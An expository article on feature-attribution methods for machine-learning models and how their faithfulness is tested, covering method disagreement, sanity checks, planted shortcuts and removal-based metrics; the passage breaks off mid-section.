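# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations and their resistance to manipulation

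## What highlighting explanations claim about a model

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for how much it contributed. These parts, or features, are the words in a text, the pixels in an image or the columns in a table row. Researchers developed most of these methods for neural networks, which have millions of parameters that people can't read to find out why a particular input led to a particular output. Some of the methods work on any model.

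A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, reads a two-hundred-word film review containing the sentence "The acting is great and the music is superb" and returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.97. A feature attribution for that output assigns a number to each of the two hundred words. The software usually colours only the top-scoring few per cent, and these coloured words are the highlight. Someone who sees "great" and "superb" in colour will conclude that the classifier called the review positive because of those words, and may then act on that conclusion by trusting the classifier, releasing it to customers or defending one of its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a heat-map of this kind is a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. That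 claim can be false, and checking it requires knowing what the numbers measure, which varies a good deal from method to method.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and let $x_i$ be feature $i$. The simplest score is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this score to image classifiers, reasoning from a linear model $w \cdot x + b$, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradients at that image. One backward pass through the network computes all of these gradients. In text models, each word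 is represented as a vector, so the usual score is the length of the gradient with respect to that vector.

Gradient-times-input multiplies each input feature by the output's gradient with respect to that feature, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if one set the input to zero. The method therefore implicitly compares the actual input with an input of all zeros.

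Both scores depend only on the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and this can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing the output depends on. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information (a black image, or a zero vector in place of each word) and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

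$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no gradients and no access to the model's internals. It deletes random subsets of words from the review, records the model's output on each mutilated copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

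$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is a copy of the original text with some words removed, and $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that marks which words remain. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it shrinks. The fit may use at most $K$ words, and their coefficients are the explanation.

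SHAP comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine handing the model its features one at a time, in some order, and noting how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F| - |S| - 1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

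$F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the output when the model has only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take $v(S)$ to be the expected output given the features in $S$. To make this computable, they commonly assume that the features are independent and draw values for the missing ones without regard to the known ones. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so for an input as long as a film review one has to sample them. They also prove that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if one replaces its distance weighting with a particular weighting by the number of words kept.

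Many language models contain attention layers, which average the model's representations of the words using weights that are never negative and sum to one. Reading these weights takes almost no extra computation, and *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) describes the usual way to get a highlight from them, which is to keep the top $k$ per cent. The weights may not reveal what drove the output, because they belong to one step of a long computation, and by that step the representation of "great" may already contain information from neighbouring words. Jacovi and Goldberg cite attention as a mechanism that people had considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.

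One further family builds the highlight into the model. In the design of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, a first network, the generator, selects words from the text, and a second, the encoder, predicts from the selected words alone. Training minimises the two together:

$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

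The first term is the prediction error, the second penalizes every selected word, and the third penalizes breaks in the selection, so that the generator picks phrases. This method guarantees only that unselected words cannot reach the encoder. They can still influence which words the generator picks, because it receives the whole review as input.

### Two words that do the same work

Strip the film review down to two features. Let $x_1 = 1$ if "great" is present and $x_2 = 1$ if "superb" is, and let the classifier compute

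$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Suppose a text contains two words, either of which is enough for a model to give a fully positive verdict, so the second adds nothing. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with this behaviour to show what they call saturation.

At the point (1, 1) the sum is 2, where the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient-times-input are both 0 for each word. Leaving out one word also gives 0, because $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1 - 1 = 0$, and the same holds for the other word. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline follows the line $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the output is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient for each word is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards, so each word gets 0.5. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the words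 can be added. In each order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word again gets 0.5.

| Score | What it measures | "great" | "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the output for a tiny change in the word's value | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | Drop in the output if this word alone goes | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Share of the rise from an empty review to the full one, along a straight line | 0.5 | 0.5 |
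| Shapley value | Average rise when the word arrives, over all orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME can give any score between these. A two-word review has four versions: intact, missing the first word, missing the second, and empty. If all four count equally in the fit, each word scores 0.5. If the intact review has a weight of 1, the one-word reviews 0.5 each and the empty review 0.1, each word scores 0.2. Both scores approach zero as the weight of the empty review approaches zero. The width $\sigma$ controls these weights, and few people who look at the highlight will see its value.

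None of these numbers is a miscalculation. It is perfectly true that the output would survive the loss of "great", and equally true that "great" and "superb" between them account for the whole distance from an empty review to a positive one. What is false is the reading that a hurried person might put on the zero, that the classifier ignored the word. Disagreement between two methods therefore does not show which of them is wrong, or that either is. (It doesn't clear them, either: a sampling estimate can be poor, and code can have bugs.)

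Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also disagree with each other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley rule splits the credit evenly. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline can also change the attribution for the same model and input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) show that for the product $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0).

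Mathematical proofs can show which attribution method follows from which requirements, but users must still choose the requirements, as well as the baseline or the values that replace missing features. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a given treatment of missing features, Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: they sum to the output together with a base value, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. Sundararajan and colleagues argued from different conditions that integrated gradients is also unique. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they provide four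 sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods.

### How far the methods disagree in practice

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured how much attribution methods disagree on a working classifier. They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews in the IMDb collection, where it reached 93.5% accuracy. They then ran seven attribution methods on it, kept the top 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) from each, and calculated what fraction of the tokens highlighted by one method were also highlighted by another.

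Two of the seven methods, DeepLIFT and layer conductance, have not come up yet. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the words. Layer conductance follows the flow of integrated gradients through the units of a chosen layer.

| | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients | Attention |
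|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Gradient × input | | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| LIME | | | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepLIFT | | | | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Layer conductance | | | | | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | | | | | | 0.24 |

A highlight of randomly chosen tokens has an overlap of 0.10 with any method's highlight, because each covers a tenth of the text. Overlap between actual methods ranges from 0.11 to 0.49, with a median of 0.19 across the 21 pairs. In a 200-token review, each method would highlight 20 tokens. LIME and gradient-times-input would share about two of them, as expected by chance. Layer conductance and integrated gradients, which are closely related methods, overlap the most and would share about ten.

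Part of the disagreement between methods may be the "great" and "superb" problem on a larger scale. A positive review repeats its verdict in many words, and methods that break near-ties differently will pick different words from the same pool. The overlap figures can't distinguish that harmless case from one in which a method has picked words that had no influence on the output. They do show that it is a mistake to take whichever method is at hand and treat its highlight as the explanation, which is a common habit.

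For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and financial firms, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described a loan denial in which the applicant's bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one explanation but counted against it according to another. In a follow-up study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or came from people who did not know how to choose.

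### Faithfulness and plausibility

When people do choose between highlights, they tend to pick the one that looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they consider it dangerous to confuse the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because nothing in it would prompt the judge to check further.

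Ribeiro and colleagues describe the opposite case. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME's highlight for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. But "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the word strongly predicted the class. The implausible highlight revealed a defect that was not apparent from the accuracy figure and would have stayed hidden if the method had been tuned to please its readers.

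This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether a highlight matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the highlight. They also object to testing faithfulness by comparison with highlights that people drew by hand. Lei and colleagues, for instance, tested their model on beer reviews and found that 96% of the words it selected for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance, against 81% for a highlight made from attention weights. That is good evidence of plausibility, but it can't be evidence of faithfulness, because an accurate highlight would score badly if the model had learned to guess the appearance rating from remarks about the smell. A model trained on all the reviews could well learn to do that, since the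 ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached any of its outputs.

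Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A highlight reduces a large computation to a few coloured words, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input where the loss shows. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think it is unproductive to keep publishing papers that refute one method after another by counterexample. They ask instead how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They also note that treating a heat-map as faithful assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. This assumption fails for the two-word review, because what "superb" adds depends entirely on whether "great" is already there.

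Researchers can test a highlighting explanation's claim about a model against the model's behaviour. They can delete the highlighted words and see whether the output changes, or, as Pruthi and colleagues propose, check whether a second model learns to imitate the first better with the highlights than without them.

### Four places where someone can alter an explanation or its score

All this assumes that everyone is acting in good faith. A company that has to justify its loan decisions, or a researcher with a new method to publish, may prefer a particular result and could interfere at four points to get it.

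A small edit to the input, such as a typo or a synonym in a review, may change which words are highlighted without changing the model's output. Evaluators can test for this by making many small edits that preserve the output and comparing the highlights before and after.

Changing the model itself offers more room for manipulation. Its owner can retrain it or wrap it in extra code so that it keeps making the same decisions, but the highlights no longer show the feature behind them, such as an applicant's race. Krishna and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to such attacks. Editing inputs won't reliably expose the manipulation, because the doctored highlights may be stable. The tester needs independent knowledge of which features the model uses, and the surest way to get it is to deliberately build a model that depends on a known feature.

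A highlight can also convey information through which words it marks. Pruthi and colleagues construct a deliberately worthless highlight that marks the first 10% of the tokens when the model's output is positive and the next 10% when it is negative. Anyone who knows this rule can tell the output from the highlight's position without reading the review. The test here is whether the choice of words reveals the label, apart from what the words mean.

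Finally, any score for a highlight depends on evaluation settings, such as how many words to keep and what to replace deleted words with. Whoever chooses these settings can raise the score without changing any highlights. An evaluator can check for this by recomputing the score for the same highlights under other settings.

A good result on one of these tests doesn't reliably carry over to the others. The worthless highlight on the opening words would pass the first test perfectly, because correcting a typo in a positive review doesn't move it as long as the output stays positive.

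## Testing highlights where the right answer is known

The correct highlight for an ordinary film review isn't known, so researchers set up cases in which they know part of the answer beforehand. In the easiest of these tests, which needs no new data, they deliberately damage the model and check whether the explanation changes.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea for image classifiers. People usually view an image's attribution as a map laid over the picture. The procedure is short:

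1. Compute the map for one image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same image again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and so on until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

A map that barely changes can't depend on what the network learned, so it can't help someone find faults in the network. A companion test corrupts the training data instead of the weights. The researchers shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and train a second network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network can only guess on new images, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

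Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting them by the gradients of the class score. Guided backpropagation failed because its pictures stayed the same however many layers had random weights. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures crisp and attractive. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without a trained model.

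Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. When the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, the maps remained similar to the originals, and a bird was still recognizable after they had randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have the value 0, so their product with any gradient is 0, and the digit's shape remains visible whatever the weights are. Randomizing the weights scrambles only which strokes count for or against the class, and a person looking at the picture would probably miss that.

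### Disputes over the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of pictures could have decided the outcome. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit and an untrained one may well do so too. The two maps will then agree even if the method works properly. Yona and Greenfeld therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. Guided backpropagation gave plainly different maps for this network and a random one. The method also passed when they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Plain gradients passed these tests too, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the results to prefer either method.

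The way of comparing maps causes trouble as well. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), takes patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps and multiplies a comparison of their means by this factor:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how far the two patches vary together, var is the variance within a patch, and $c$ is a small constant. Suppose the patches are unrelated noise with equal means and a variance of 0.05 each. The covariance is then 0 and the comparison of means gives 1. With $c = 0.0009$, a usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the similarity is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.009, which counts as an excellent result in this test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this more generally and conclude that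 one can't separate the effect of randomising the model from the amount of noise in the maps. Gradients of common networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why they do well in the test.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising layers from the output down. The lower layers keep their learned weights, so they pass the same features upwards. If they don't respond to a stretch of grass in the photograph, no layer above them can, and a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. In ResNet-34, which has them, the scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a layer still correlated with the scores before. If randomisation changes a model only a little, a faithful map should also change only a little.

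Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version randomises from the input upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison. Averaging reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise seems to explain part of the old ranking, though a modest part. Their other version does without similarity. It calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the histogram of a map's scores, a measure of how disorderly they are, and takes the relative rise once every weight is random:

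$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the randomised model. None of the ten methods was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

The test is still useful for catching gross failures. If a map stays the same after every weight is replaced, on a task where trained and untrained networks should respond to different things, the map is unsuitable for debugging a model. A map that changes may still be wrong. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but random noise would also have given low similarity.

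### Planting a shortcut in text

To check whether a highlight is right, one needs a model whose reasons are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created such models in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by putting artificial tokens into the training data of text classifiers. They used short film-review sentences, full IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They added 20% more examples to each dataset by inserting tokens not found in the original data into real texts and setting the label by a rule. Under the simplest rule, one token means negative and another means positive. A harder rule applies only if a further token is also present, and a third depends on the order of two tokens. For the rules that need two tokens, they also inserted single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a strange token alone would not mark an example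 as artificial.

This test is valid only if the model learned the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore ran the model on texts that all contained the shortcut, and its accuracy was at least 99.7% on every such test set. A model of the same design trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts. This shows that nothing else in those texts reveals the label, so the first model had learned the shortcut. On ordinary texts, the first model lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so it was still a working classifier.

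With $k$ planted tokens in each text, the score for a method is the share of them among its $k$ top-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

The results below are for the IMDb reviews, using BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes words in order. The integrated-gradients baseline replaces each word with a mask token in BERT and an unknown-word token in the LSTM.

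| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

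The plain gradient, which gives both words of the two-word review a score of zero, is the best of the four methods on BERT but recovers only about half of each planted pair on the LSTM. All four methods look perfect on the LSTM when tested with a single token, so that test alone would have missed this weakness.

Settings that are rarely reported with a highlight matter just as much. For the single-token rule on BERT, integrated gradients scores 0.99 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.59 with a zero vector and 0.28 with padding tokens. The gradient method does well when it scores each word by the length of its gradient vector, but when it averages the vector's components instead, its precision on BERT never exceeds 0.46.

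All these figures come from a single training run. The rules are also an easier test than ordinary language, because none of them has two tokens that would each be enough on its own. The gradient's good results therefore don't show how it would treat "great" and "superb" in a real review.

### Planting a cue in images

A researcher who plants a cue knows where to look for it, but an engineer inspecting a finished model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, compared the two situations using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of children who had not reached puberty.

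They verified that a model used the cue by adding it to images that the model had assigned to other classes, and measuring how often the output switched to the cue's class $j$:

$$\mathrm{SC}_j = \Pr\bigl[\hat y(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \neq j\bigr]$$

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as dependent on the cue. The normal models used for comparison scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

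When the researchers knew the cue and put it in the image, feature attributions could reveal a model's dependence on the tag or the stripes, but they were worse at revealing dependence on the blur. They also marked the cue in models whose outputs hardly depended on it, which is a clear failure of faithfulness.

Adebayo and colleagues imitated an engineer who doesn't know the cue by comparing maps from the dependent and normal models on clean images. No method reliably distinguished the models. This is weaker evidence against the attributions themselves, because even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. The problem may be the choice of images to inspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

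The same researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Some saw attribution maps, and others saw explanations based on named concepts, influential training images, or predictions alone. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible cues. Among those who had been warned, only the concept-based explanations helped, and only when the cues were visible. These classifiers had learned to rely on the cues through their training data. Detecting a model that its owner has altered to conceal a feature is even harder.

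### Birds with removable parts

A planted cue reveals only one cause of a model's predictions. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) address this by rendering the entire image. Their 50,000 training and 500 test images show 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They can remove a part, such as the beak, from any bird and measure how far the model's score for its species falls. They then compare these drops with the total attribution inside each part.

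Deleting a part from a photograph normally produces an image unlike any the model was trained on. Hesse and colleagues avoid this by including birds with missing parts in the training data. When the remaining parts fit several species, the model learns to give each of those species equal probability. The researchers also check that the model relies on the bird rather than the background, by removing background objects and counting how many removals lower the species' score by less than 5%.

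The two-word problem also arises with birds. If the wings alone identify a species, and so do the beak and tail together, removing the wings may change nothing. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that scoring parts one by one assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real network may not do. Another of their scores partly addresses this by comparing the highlight with every set of parts sufficient to identify the species and keeping the best match. In this example, a highlight on the wings gets 1, and a highlight on the beak and feet gets 0.5. A highlight on the whole bird would also get 1, so Hesse and colleagues penalise irrelevant parts separately.

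FunnyBirds is still in use. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) includes it among its tests of faithfulness. The ground truth in FunnyBirds consists of effects measured on the model being tested, so it is more reliable than any judgement about what a model should have used. However, a method that does well on cartoon birds may not do well on X-rays.

### Agreement with human marks

Medical researchers often compare a map with a radiologist's outline of the lesion. As with the hand-marked beer reviews, agreement is evidence only that the map is plausible, because the classifier may be using something else in the scan.

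Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested what happens when a training method improves the overlap. The method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, adds a term to the training objective that encourages the map of a flipped or cropped image to match the original image's map, flipped or cropped the same way. They trained networks with and without it to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. To assess faithfulness, they used three removal scores, which track how the model's output changes as pixels are removed or restored in the order the map ranks them.

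| | Ordinary training | With the extra term | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | higher |
| Top-scoring pixel lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | higher |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | higher |
| Insertion | 0.73 | 0.78 | higher |
| Deletion | 0.36 | 0.41 | lower |
| Iterative removal of regions | 0.57 | 0.57 | higher |

Overlap with the tumour clearly increased. One removal score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the changes were no bigger than the spread between the five test splits. The experiment shows that better overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. It can't show that this kind of training never helps faithfulness, because it used only one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed.

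The ordinary network classified 94.87% of the pituitary tumours correctly, but the map's top-scoring pixel lay inside the tumour only 7.13% of the time. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model is using the wrong evidence. Earlier work on the same dataset showed that information outside the tumour, such as the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy, can predict the tumour's type. Comparing the map with the tumour's outline cannot determine which explanation is correct.

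### What a complete attribution leaves open

Some questions about a model cannot be answered from its attribution scores, even if the scores are computed flawlessly. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for certain questions about a model's behaviour near an input, scores from complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than guessing. Sarpong and Commey cite this theorem for a broader claim, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

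Completeness is the property described earlier for integrated gradients, except that the comparison may be with an average over several baseline inputs instead of one. The relevant consequence of linearity is that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. The theorem also assumes that the possible models include some that bend between the baseline and the input, as neural networks can. It applies only to questions about a neighbourhood of the input small enough to exclude the baseline.

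One feature is enough to see the difficulty. Take two models,

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in both. But $h$ overshoots on the way, peaking at 1.125 when $x = 0.75$, and is coming down again by the time it reaches the input. At $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is $+1$ and that of $h$ is $3 - 4x = -1$. If $x$ were an applicant's income and the output a loan score, a small rise in income would help under $f$ and hurt under $h$.

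$h$ is one of many such functions. For any $s$, the function $x + (s-1)(x^2 - x)$ runs from 0 to 1 over the same interval and has slope $s$ at the end. Suppose a rule uses the score to predict the direction of the slope, and it predicts "rising" with probability $p$ when the score is 1. The rule is then right with probability $p$ on $f$ and $1 - p$ on $h$, so its average accuracy on the two is 1/2, the same as a coin toss. Adding functions of other features to both models doesn't help, because linearity keeps the score of $x$ unchanged.

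A complete score still correctly measures the change in output from the baseline to the input, which is 1 for both models. Someone who knows that the model is a straight line can also calculate its slope from the score. The theorem concerns what can happen among possible models and gives no estimate of how often it happens in trained ones. In BERT, a trained model, integrated gradients found the single token planted in IMDb reviews 99% of the time.

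The theorem doesn't apply to methods that aren't complete. The gradient at $x = 1$ distinguishes $f$ from $h$, although it gives no information about the distance from the baseline. One can also skip attribution and run the model on a slightly different input. At $x = 1.1$, $f$ gives 1.1 and $h$ gives 0.88, which answers the applicant's question.

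## Scoring highlights by removing or keeping features

Running the model on an altered input can also test a highlight, without a planted cue or artificial bird. If a classifier called a review positive because of the highlighted words, deleting those words should lower its confidence, and keeping only those words should leave its confidence roughly unchanged.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

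DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave these two checks their standard form for text. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the model's confidence in class $j$, the class it predicts for the full input $x$. Let $r$ be the highlight and $x \setminus r$ the input without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

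A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If the classifier's confidence is 0.97 on the whole text, 0.40 without the highlight and 0.90 on the highlight alone, comprehensiveness is 0.57 and sufficiency is 0.07. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the highlight raises confidence, which counts against the highlight as an explanation. Sufficiency is negative when confidence is higher on the highlight alone than on the whole text.

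If we add a third word, "film", to the two-word review, the classifier still computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ from "great" and "superb" and ignores "film".

| Highlight | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great", "superb" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "great" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "film" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Highlighting only "great" gets a comprehensiveness score of 0, the same as the irrelevant highlight, because "superb" keeps the review positive after "great" is removed. Sufficiency gives those two highlights different scores, but it scores "great" the same as the complete highlight. Evaluators therefore report both measures.

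The two metrics' blind spots are reversed when a model needs both words. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" only if it sees "not" and "bad" together. Highlighting only "bad" then scores 1 on comprehensiveness, which is as good as highlighting the full phrase. It also scores 1 on sufficiency, where lower is better, so it does as poorly as highlighting an irrelevant word such as "film".

A highlight that covers the entire review does perfectly on both scores, so the comparison is only meaningful at a fixed size. DeYoung and colleagues set the size for each dataset to the average length of the passages that people marked. The human marks therefore decide how many words to highlight but not which ones. Because any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they also average over several:

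$$\frac{1}{|B| + 1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \bigl[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\bigr]$$

Here $r_k$ contains the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, $|B|$ is the number of these cut-offs, and $k = 0$ means removing nothing. In a 200-token review, the cut-offs are 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens. Average sufficiency is calculated in the same way.

The evaluator also chooses which output to track and on what scale. The same change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, moves a probability near 1 less than one near 0.5. If removing a word lowers the log-odds by 1, a confidence of 0.97 falls to 0.92, while a confidence of 0.60 falls to 0.36. Comprehensiveness, measured in probability, is 0.05 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, so an average over many reviews gives more weight to those about which the model was unsure.

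### Perturbation, deletion and insertion curves

Instead of cutting once, an evaluator can remove features one after another and watch the output change. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed this procedure for regions of an image, because until then people had mostly judged heat-maps by eye. The resulting score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For an input with $N$ features it is the average drop in output over all the steps:

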